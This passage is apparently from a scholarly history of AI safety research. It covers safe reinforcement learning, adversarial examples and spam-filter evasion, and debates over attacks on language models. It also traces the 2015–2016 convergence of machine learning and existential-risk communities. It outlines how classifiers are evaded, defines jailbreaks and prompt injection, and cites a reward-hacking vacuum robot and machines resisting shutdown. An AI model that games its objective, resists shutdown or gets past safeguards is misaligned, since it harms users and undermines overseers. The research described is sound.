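Safe reinforcement learning was a sizeable subfield by 2015, when García and Fernández surveyed it. They define it as learning policies for problems where it is important that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints, during learning, in use or both. Their main comparison has 30 entries, the earliest from 1992, with applications including helicopter control and tax collection in New York State. They divide the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. Most of the first kind are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, with little attention to accidents along the way, so safe reinforcement learning includes work that is not about safe exploration.

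These researchers gave mostly practical reasons for their work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) aimed to make learned control more reliable and improve its performance. Two years later, Perkins and Barto added that learning agents might behave in ways their designers did not expect, and that exploration could be costly or dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most physical systems would break before exploring much. García and Fernández also wanted to avoid damage. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, they tested their method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

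Ordinary research funders also funded this work. Moldovan and Abbeel acknowledged support from the US National Science Foundation, the US Army, the Sloan Foundation and Intel. Weld and Etzioni had grants from their university, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research.

Weld and Etzioni came closer than the others to the later concern with alignment. They asked how to stop machines from harming us as they carry out our orders, and thought the question would become more pressing as machines grew more powerful. But they warned that society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe, not that machines would escape human control. On a loose definition of alignment, their paper is at least a precursor.

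These papers support the engineering view more through their links to control theory than through their links to safety engineering. Perkins and Barto took Lyapunov's method from control theory and extended its theorems, which is strong evidence of influence. They also discussed Gordon's work on rechecking learning agents. Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how the safety of agents relates to Leveson's work on software safety, so they knew of the system safety tradition but had not yet connected their work to it.

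Alexander Hans and colleagues used "safe exploration" in a paper title in 2008. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems* used the phrase for one of its five problems, which it described as arguably the most studied of them.

### Constraints on neural networks

The older algorithms work best when the states are few enough to list or the designer knows a good deal about the system. A neural network that controls a walking robot may have thousands of parameters and no usable list of states. In 2017 Joshua Achiam, Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for training such networks under a limit on expected cost. At each update, the algorithm uses recent experience to estimate how a change in the network would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy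 close to the old one. The policies must stay close because the experience comes from the old policy, so the estimates are less reliable for a very different one.

Achiam and his colleagues proved a limit on how far the true cost could exceed *d* after an update:

excess ≤ √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest allowed change in the policy, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can raise the expected cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The guarantee is valid but can be too weak to rule anything out, so in practice users depend on the estimates being accurate.

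*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) used Lyapunov functions to turn the limit on total cost in a constrained decision process into a condition on the agent's choice in each state. Its example was still an ordinary engineering concern, a robot that must not irrevocably damage its own hardware.

In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. Robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazardous areas or hitting fragile vases. The designers counted these mistakes separately from the reward, and recommended constrained reinforcement learning as the main way to formulate safe exploration. Simple methods that adjusted a penalty for mistakes kept to the limit on them better than Constrained Policy Optimization did. But all the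 agents started with no information about what was dangerous, so they had to make mistakes to learn, as García and Fernández had warned.

In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University also applied the adjustable penalty to language models. They trained one model to predict how helpful an answer was and another to predict how harmful it was, then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm within a limit. The mathematics was nearly the same as in the drone example, with harmful answers in place of crashes.

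*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first released by Gu, Yang and colleagues in 2022, observed that safe control had a long history but research on safe reinforcement learning algorithms was still at an early stage. The constrained approach was still in use in 2025, when Borong Zhang and colleagues applied it in *SafeVLA* to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. They reported that it reduced the total cost of safety violations by about 84 percent compared with the best earlier method. The limit applied to expected cost, as it did for the delivery drones, and the robots still committed some violations.

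## Adversarial examples and robustness to changed data

H-infinity control treats the wind as if it were an opponent, but spam filters face real opponents, spammers who see which messages are blocked and rewrite them. Computer scientists were studying this contest by 2004, about ten years before most machine learning researchers took an interest in adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong.

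### Spam filters and their opponents

Many early spam filters scored each word, positively if it was more common in spam and negatively if it was more common in ordinary mail, and blocked any message whose total exceeded a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and a spammer who wants to get past it with as little effort as possible.

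Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold. The spammer could disguise the name of his product, which would remove 3 points but cost him 5 in lost sales. Or he could add some innocent words, which would remove 3.5 points and cost him only 2, because the message becomes a little harder to read. He will add the words if reaching the inbox is worth more than 2 to him.

Dalvi and his colleagues showed how to calculate the easiest way to disguise each message, and they built a filter that accounted for the possibility that an innocent-looking message was disguised spam. In their experiments, this filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. They also explained that existing methods for data that change over time were not enough, because those methods did not account for changes made in response to the filter itself.

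Earlier work assumed that the spammer knew the filter's exact scores. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) they studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones get through. They proved that this is often enough to defeat a filter that adds up scores, so keeping the scores secret gives limited protection. If each word is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker needs only a manageable number of attempts to find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is true even though it can be computationally infeasible to work out which words affect the filter at all.

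In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Marco Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that deceive a trained model, and suggested defences against both.

By then it was clear that filters that added up scores were easy to fool, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025 percent of the files. They said they had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the model's complexity hid the features it relied on.

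The same year, Šrndić and Laskov joined Battista Biggio, Igino Corona and others in writing *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which proved this hope wrong. The earlier attack had failed because it was designed for simpler models. The new one used the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the model's output fastest. With it, the group could evade nonlinear models, including neural networks, often after practising on a substitute model they had trained themselves.

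### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar result from a different direction. They wanted to understand what image networks learn, and the first half of their paper asks whether individual units in a network have meanings. They then looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture the wrong label. If *x* is the picture, *f* the network and *l* the wrong label, the task is to find the smallest *r* for which

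f(x + r) = l

They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried, and the changes were very hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

On handwritten digits, changes designed to fool a network made it wrong every time, though they averaged only about 6 percent of the range from black to white. When random noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, the network still read about half of them correctly. Pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates between 2 and 87 percent depending on the pair, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

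Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They then changed each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can store, too little for a person to notice, and the network classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

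They explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose someone may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every input in the direction that its weight makes harmful, which shifts the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If the model labels a picture "panda" when its score is above 0, a downward shift of 1 changes the label of a picture that scores 0.8. No input changes by more than 0.01, but all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction. If their directions were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and with equal weights the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundred times smaller.

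Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that designers build deep networks, which are not linear, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that a quick attack based on this idea made one digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

Like a spammer evading a filter, the attacker who altered the panda image pushes a sum across a threshold, but does so with tiny changes to many pixels rather than large changes to a few words.

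In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, when the results on deep networks became widely known. They trace it to spam research in 2004, and mention earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with plastic copies. A leading machine learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007, and a separate workshop series on AI and security held its tenth meeting in 2017. Biggio and Roli add that deep learning researchers rediscovered several things security researchers already knew, such as how to use substitute models.

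Biggio and Roli have an interest in the matter, since some of the neglected work is their own, but the dates support them. However, the dates show only that this work came first. Biggio and Roli describe the two discoveries of 2013 as parallel and say that the discoveries "started from different premises", an account they also attribute to Goodfellow, who worked on the Szegedy paper. On this evidence, the spam research came before the panda example but probably did not lead to it. The two groups did later read and answer each other, so two lines of research met here too, but they began in computer security and in curiosity about neural networks, not in concern about superintelligence.

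### Training against the worst case

An obvious remedy is to include altered examples in the training data. Szegedy's group had tried this, but finding the alterations was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues used their quicker method to cut a digit-recognition network's error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. They also welcomed a slight drop in error on ordinary digits, a benefit unrelated to security.

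Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into a general objective. Where ordinary training minimises the average of the loss L(θ, x, y), for parameters θ, input *x* and correct label *y*, they proposed

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer minimum, the designer chooses parameters that keep even that damage small. In practice, the computer searches for a damaging change to each training picture, adjusts the parameters to do better on the changed pictures, and repeats.

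For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the worst change lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose model A uses 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 and gives a picture of a panda a score of 0.8. Model B uses 100 inputs with weights of 0.3 and gives it 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the worst change lowers A's score by 1, to −0.2, and B's by 0.3, to 0.2. Only B still classifies the picture correctly under attack, although ordinary training favors A on this picture because its original score is higher.

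Mądry and colleagues traced objectives of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, citing his papers from 1939 and 1945. H-infinity control and the worst-case rule that Varshney recommended belong to the same family of ideas, so adversarial training comes partly from work in statistics and optimization that is older than AI safety by any account. The US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation funded the group.

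If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the model. But this loss is very hard to calculate exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and kept finding about the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence, but weaker than the proofs Reluplex produced for small networks.

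In their tests on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, adversarial training made a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered photographs. An ordinary network classified 95.2 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly. After adversarial training, a network of the same design classified 87.3 percent correctly, and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They called this robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory". They also found that robust classification requires a larger network. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed under adversarial training and assigned every picture to the same category.

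### Changed data without an opponent

Most changes in data don't come from an attacker looking for a model's weak points. For example, a model trained on summer flights may later be used on winter flights. Statisticians developed their own methods for this problem, separately from the work on spam filters and adversarial images.

Let p₀ be the training distribution and p\* the distribution in use. The usual starting point is the covariate shift assumption, which says that the inputs may become more or less common but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same:

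p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x)

If this is true, the designer can correct for the shift by giving each training example the weight

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

In a method called importance weighting, an input that is three times as common in use as it was in training counts three times. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a well-known analysis of the method in 2000.

Take again the two wing-angle models, A with errors of 1 in summer and 12 in winter, and B with errors of 2 and 6. A had the lower average error because 90 percent of the recordings came from summer. Now an Arctic airline wants to use one of them, and 80 percent of its flights are in winter. Each summer recording gets the weight 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and each winter recording gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted averages are

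A: 0.9 × 0.22 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 × 12 ≈ 9.8

B: 0.9 × 0.22 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 × 6 ≈ 5.2

The airline should choose B. It can work this out from how common each kind of input is on its own flights, without measuring the true wing angle on any of them.

The correction makes the answer depend mostly on the winter recordings, a tenth of the data, because each now counts 36 times as much as a summer one. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 recordings weighted like this are only about as informative as 155 recordings from the airline's own flights. If the training data contained no winter flights, the correction would be impossible.

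A more serious problem is that the covariate shift assumption may be false. Suppose ice forms on the Arctic aircraft's sensors in a way it never did on the training flights. A pattern of readings that used to mean an angle of 5 degrees might now mean 8. The airline could record thousands of flights without noticing, because the readings may look normal. If two fleets had identical readings, but the pattern meant 5 degrees in one and 8 in the other, no calculation could tell them apart without labels. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* called the assumption untestable and warned that it could lead to silent failures.

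Importance weighting is also of little use against an attacker, because it needs a fixed p\*, and a spammer changes his messages again as soon as the filter has adjusted. Adversarial training prepares a model for every change in the set *S*, such as shifts of up to 8 steps in each colour value, but an Arctic winter changes images in ways outside that set. "Robustness research" may therefore refer to either of two subjects with different histories and mostly different mathematics.

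### The dispute over realistic threats

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small changes to images, and many presented this work as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would carry out such attacks. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only by making changes people would not notice, and found no convincing example.

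Real attackers usually have more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind. Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

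They also argued that some defences could make a system less secure. An attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Mądry's training raised the error on unaltered photographs from 4.8 to 12.7 percent, so this attacker would succeed more often against the defended network. Protection against small changes also did not extend to large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, also from Mądry's group, by drawing a random line across each digit. A person could still read the digits, but it typically took only six attempts to find a line that made the network fail.

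They exempted earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism, because the attackers there were real. Biggio and Roli had already made a related complaint from a security perspective. They thought it was a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible, since an attacker would rather make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

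Goodfellow was one of the paper's five authors, but he disagreed with part of it and said so in the text. He argued that a standard test set does not represent the conditions a deployed system will face, and that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether he can find one easily and repeat it. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers appear. Mądry's figures can illustrate this. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked photograph wrong, and attackers supply a fraction *p* of the photographs. The defended network is more accurate overall when

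87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p > 95.2(1 − p)

which is true when *p* is above about 15 percent. A photo service with few attackers should keep the ordinary network, while a filter for banned images might need the other one.

Goodfellow also defended studying small changes as basic research. He and his colleagues had intended them in 2014 as an easy-to-measure toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. According to the paper, they had not yet done so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Nicholas Carlini wrote with Goodfellow and others, gives a further reason. A network can be more accurate than people on ordinary pictures and still do no better than guessing on slightly altered ones, which suggests that it makes its decisions in a very different way. This is a good reason to study small changes even if no attacker ever uses them, but it does not answer the objection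 about security.

Four years after Gilmer's paper, practitioners were still unconvinced. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulator for contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey of organisations that use machine learning. Most knew about adversarial examples but lacked the tools to deal with them, and one said the subject "looks futuristic".

### Robustness and language models

Large language models have made the threat much more plausible. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, and many ordinary users have tried one. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read while working for someone else.

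Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, published in the 2026 proceedings of a leading machine learning conference, that even the toy problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that researchers still do not fully understand why the weakness exists. Two of the four authors, Javier Rando and Carlini, give their affiliation as Anthropic, an AI company that also employs alignment researchers.

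They argue that the same questions are harder for language models, partly because it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a picture shows a panda or a gibbon, and people without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. The attacker also has no natural limit. Researchers had to limit changes to images, because if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. A language model should never produce certain harmful answers whatever the input, so any text is a potential attack. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker can alter those as well.

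This undermines the method that Mądry's group used. Their training needs a program that can find something close to the worst input. Gradients make that possible for images because colour values can change in very small steps, but words can't change that way. Rando and colleagues report that automated searches over text are inefficient and that skilled people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Developers can train a model to resist the attacks they know about, but they have no good way to generate the worst ones.

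It is also hard to tell whether a defence works. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it will get an excellent score even though it misses the same harmful answers. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

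Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, and that a rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable.

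They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding, rather than to demonstrate an immediate danger, return to narrow, precisely defined problems like the small-change rules once used for images. Critics complained in 2018 that those rules were precise but had little to do with real attackers. Language models do face real attackers, but researchers have not yet agreed on rules that would let them measure progress.

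## The view that separate streams met in 2015 and 2016

On the merger view, people who feared superintelligence and people who worried about unreliable machine learning worked separately until about 2015, then began to write research agendas together and attend the same meetings. This would parallel the history of adversarial examples, which security researchers and neural network researchers discovered for different reasons before they read each other's papers.

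### Amodei's account

In August 2016, two months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Dario Amodei explained on a Future of Life Institute podcast how he came to write it. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2016), his interest in safety grew out of ordinary failures. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers did very well on similar speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google, where he worked next, photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. Reinforcement learning worried him more, because such systems would control physical things directly.

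He looked for earlier work and found a fair amount, but it had a "staggered nature". Papers on one kind of failure had little to do with papers on another, many dealt with a single application, and much of the work was older than the recent advances in neural networks. He also described "another stream" of people from outside machine learning, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than humans. He had known their work for some time and found it thought-provoking, but believed researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were already building. He and his co-authors wrote for the "middle space" between the two.

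Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They list a "futurist community" among several neighbouring groups and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

Amodei described his own reasons soon after the event, so his account is better evidence of motive than Krueger's recollection a decade later. But he was speaking to an organisation concerned with existential risk, and a middle position was convenient to claim in front of both audiences. His description of the literature also suggests more than two streams, since the machine learning papers he found were disconnected from each other.

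One remark by Amodei fits the single-origin view better. He said he disagreed with "the AI safety community", meaning people worried about long-term risk. He accepted that their extreme scenarios might happen eventually, but wanted to study problems he could test on real systems. So even after putting "AI safety" in the title of a paper about cleaning robots, he used the name for the narrower group, as Krueger says insiders did.

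According to Amodei, both audiences liked the paper. Oren Etzioni, who had written *The First Law of Robotics* with Daniel Weld in 1994 and was by now a prominent critic of worries about superintelligence, said these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness. People worried about long-term risk could recognise their fears in the paper as side effects or reward hacking in a far more powerful machine. Two groups finding a shared subject would explain this reception, but so would a skilful appeal to both.

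### The research priorities of 2015

The first prominent attempt to put both kinds of research into one plan came in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter after a conference on the future of AI. More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the agenda that went with the letter. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Daniel Dewey studied superintelligence at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute.

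They sort the technical work under four headings and go through them twice, first for near-future systems and then for systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

| Heading | Question | Origin of the near-term work | Long-term concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Formal methods, control theory | Machines that modify themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Software engineering, machine ethics | Machines whose values differ from ours |
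| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Computer security | Machines that attack from inside their own confinement |
| Control | Can I fix it once it is running? | Research on people working with automation, debates about autonomous weapons | Machines that resist shutdown |

Verification means showing that a system satisfies formal requirements. Russell and his co-authors point to seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof that it matches its specification. For systems that learn, they cite Pulina and Tacchella's method for checking neural networks, Spears's work on adaptive agents, and adaptive control theory. For the long-term problem of verifying a machine that may rewrite itself many times, they cite MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle.

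Validity concerns what a proof leaves out. A verification theorem has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and his co-authors illustrate the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If a room contains 50 grams of dirt, the designer expects the robot to collect 50 grams and stop. But if it can empty its container onto the floor and start again, it can collect 500 grams in ten rounds, which is ten times better by its own requirement. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can show that a requirement is the right one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

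The distinction between verification and validity comes from software engineering, where Barry Boehm was using almost the same pair of questions by 1984. Russell and his co-authors place the alignment problem under validity. They say that even the whole body of law, taken literally, would guide a machine poorly, because legislators assume that the people who apply a law already share its background values. One method they suggest is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had written about in 1998 and in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do. An established machine learning researcher was offering a tool from his own field for a problem that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made prominent, which is the kind of exchange we would expect if the merger view is right.

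Near-term security research is about keeping attackers out, for example with hardware and software that block common exploits. In the long term, designers may also need to contain the AI system itself, an idea Yampolskiy had already borrowed from computer security.

"Control" here means that people keep the ability to intervene. It has little to do with control theory, which Russell and his co-authors discuss under verification. A near-term example is how a self-driving car should hand over control to its driver, and the long-term counterpart is the off-switch problem.

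In the agenda, Russell and his co-authors use the same four headings for near-term and long-term problems, but no work they cite under the near-term headings appears again under the long-term ones. The near-term references are mostly to researchers in verification, security and robotics. The long-term ones draw heavily on MIRI, Bostrom and Omohundro, along with some computer scientists who study rational decisions. This is good evidence that the literatures were still largely separate at the start of 2015. It also means that the agenda presented the two sets of problems together without yet using the results of one to solve the other.

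The streams were never completely separate. MIRI had cited Spears and Rushby in August 2014, and its distinction between verification-directed and requirements-directed research closely resembles the 2015 agenda's distinction between verification and validity. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, gave feedback on the agenda and may have passed the idea on, but both groups could have taken it from a software engineering textbook.

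Mainstream AI researchers had also discussed superintelligence before 2015. In 2008 and 2009, the main American association for AI research held a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members were generally sceptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves, but wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Proponents of the merger view can argue that this contact led to little joint work, but it still makes 2015 look less like a first meeting.

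### Steinhardt and Christiano in 2015

In 2015, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, wrote the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He asked whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it also needs precautions that a bridge does not.

He thought the answer to the bridge question was plainly yes, and that machine learning did not yet meet even that standard. The problems he described can arise without superintelligence. Machine learning models were opaque and hard to divide into parts that engineers could check separately. They were also fragile, and nobody could say when a model trained in one situation would work in another. He cited a program for recognising names in text that was 92 percent accurate on one set of documents and 58 percent accurate on another that looked much the same.

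Steinhardt tentatively answered yes to the question about extra precautions. He counted only harms that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. Some of his examples, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, do not depend on machines that surpass people. But he also argued that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values. Suppose a delivery drone underestimates the wind. It will miss its landing spots, and it can use the misses to correct its estimate. But if its designers forgot to penalise near misses with pedestrians, nothing the drone observes will show that the reward is wrong. He thought this difference was fundamental and that better methods would not remove it.

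This argument's conclusion is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Steinhardt rejected the thesis in its strongest form. He reasoned from what training data can teach, a more natural starting point for a machine learning researcher than the space of possible minds. He then proposed research that he thought would help with both kinds of risk, including ways to learn values from imperfect evidence and to make a system's reasoning transparent.

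In *The Steering Problem*, one of several essays he posted online around this time, Paul Christiano asked how to use a machine's human-level abilities to build a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. According to Taylor (2016), he also argued in 2015 that if alignment methods stop working as systems become more intelligent, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. A developer would then have to give up performance for safety, and competitors might not. Christiano therefore wanted methods that would keep working on much more capable systems, a stricter requirement than fixing the failures of present ones.

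Amodei and colleagues write that informal posts by two of them inspired parts of *Concrete Problems*. The two were almost certainly Steinhardt and Christiano. Their posts partly support the merger view because one began with brittle classifiers and the other with very capable machines, but both recommended research on machine learning.

But they already knew each other, and their fields overlapped. Steinhardt thanked Christiano for comments on his draft, along with Nate Soares of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the Stanford machine learning researcher Percy Liang. In 2014 Christiano had published a paper with Yudkowsky and others that used Löb's theorem to show how programs could cooperate. So at least Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had worked with the "futurist community" before the supposed merger.

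### The meetings of 2016

Much of the public contact took place within about a week. On 21 June 2016 Google announced *Concrete Problems*, and Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Two days later, Steinhardt's workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" met in New York at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In his call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked in the past would keep working on new or even hostile inputs. His examples of where this mattered were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

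Four days later, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh opened two days of meetings on safety and control for AI, the second held jointly with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The stated aim was to bring together people who develop AI, people who apply it and people who work on assurance (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence*). The invitation was also forwarded to a mailing list for system safety engineers (Petras, 2016, *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*).

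Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers. On the first day, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft spoke about errors that designers do not know to look for, and brought up superintelligence. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute discussed how hard it is to specify values and the intermediate aims that a capable system might adopt. Amodei presented the problems from his paper, and the software engineer Claire Le Goues compared them with ordinary bugs.

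The public day had 17 speakers besides the hosts, and none represented an organisation founded out of concern about existential risk. Claire Tomlin, who had worked on the reachability method that kept a learning quadrotor from crashing, appeared in a session on algorithms and "intrinsic safety". Tom Dietterich, president of the association that had held the 2008 panel, talked about robustness to things a system's model leaves out. A session on mathematical reasoning included Kathleen Fisher, who had worked on a military programme for provably secure software that the 2015 agenda cites. The last session, on systems and safety engineering, included speakers from Uber and the car parts maker ZF. William Scherlis, the organiser, told Spice that he wanted to build safety into engineering practice while that practice was still forming (*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered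 for Safety and Control*, 2016).

Participants at the same event had different concerns. By one attendee's account, nobody asked Mallah about his talk in the panel that followed, and most participants did not take long-term risk seriously. They worried instead that an early accident would frighten the public and cut off funding for AI.

Steinhardt's workshop met again in Barcelona in December, at the conference now called NeurIPS. His fellow organisers were Liang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Zinkevich (2016) gave a talk called *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning*. Tygar (2016) also spoke, and he had been one of Barreno's co-authors on *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* ten years earlier. A panel took up the question *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

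### Merger or recruitment

The main objection is that one side arranged and paid for much of this contact. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter, its president co-wrote the agenda, and its grant programme supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop. In their abstract, in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers present the workshop as a way to strengthen "reliability engineering" for machine learning. CSER, in its own page titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, describes it as a showcase for 29 AI safety papers and says such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". A critic could conclude that the streams did not merge, and that one side used its funding to persuade machine learning researchers to work on its question,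 under a title chosen so as not to put them off.

This is a serious objection, and it fits Krueger's account of why people adopted the name. A defender of the merger view can answer that money explains who brought the participants together, but not the expertise they already had. Tygar was publishing on attacks against learning systems six years before CSER was founded. The objection also doesn't explain the Pittsburgh meetings, which a university and the White House hosted and where most speakers had come to discuss cars, software and defence. A similar public meeting could have taken place without the existential-risk organisations, with almost the same programme.

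The recruiters' own research also helps to distinguish the two explanations. If they wanted only recruits, they had little reason to change it. In 2014 MIRI put new mathematical theory ahead of building on current verification methods, but by June 2016 it was moving towards machine learning. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists a talk by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor about a new project on how to direct a very capable system built with algorithms like those of modern machine learning. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on the same day, and a weekend workshop on robustness followed. This looks more like exchange than recruitment, although rapid progress in machine learning might have led MIRI to the same project without any meetings.

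## Where the five problems of the 2016 agenda came from

Supporters of all three views can point to *Concrete Problems*, which Amodei told Conn he wrote for the space between two groups. The paper cites 170 works, so we can trace the origin of each of its five problems separately.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

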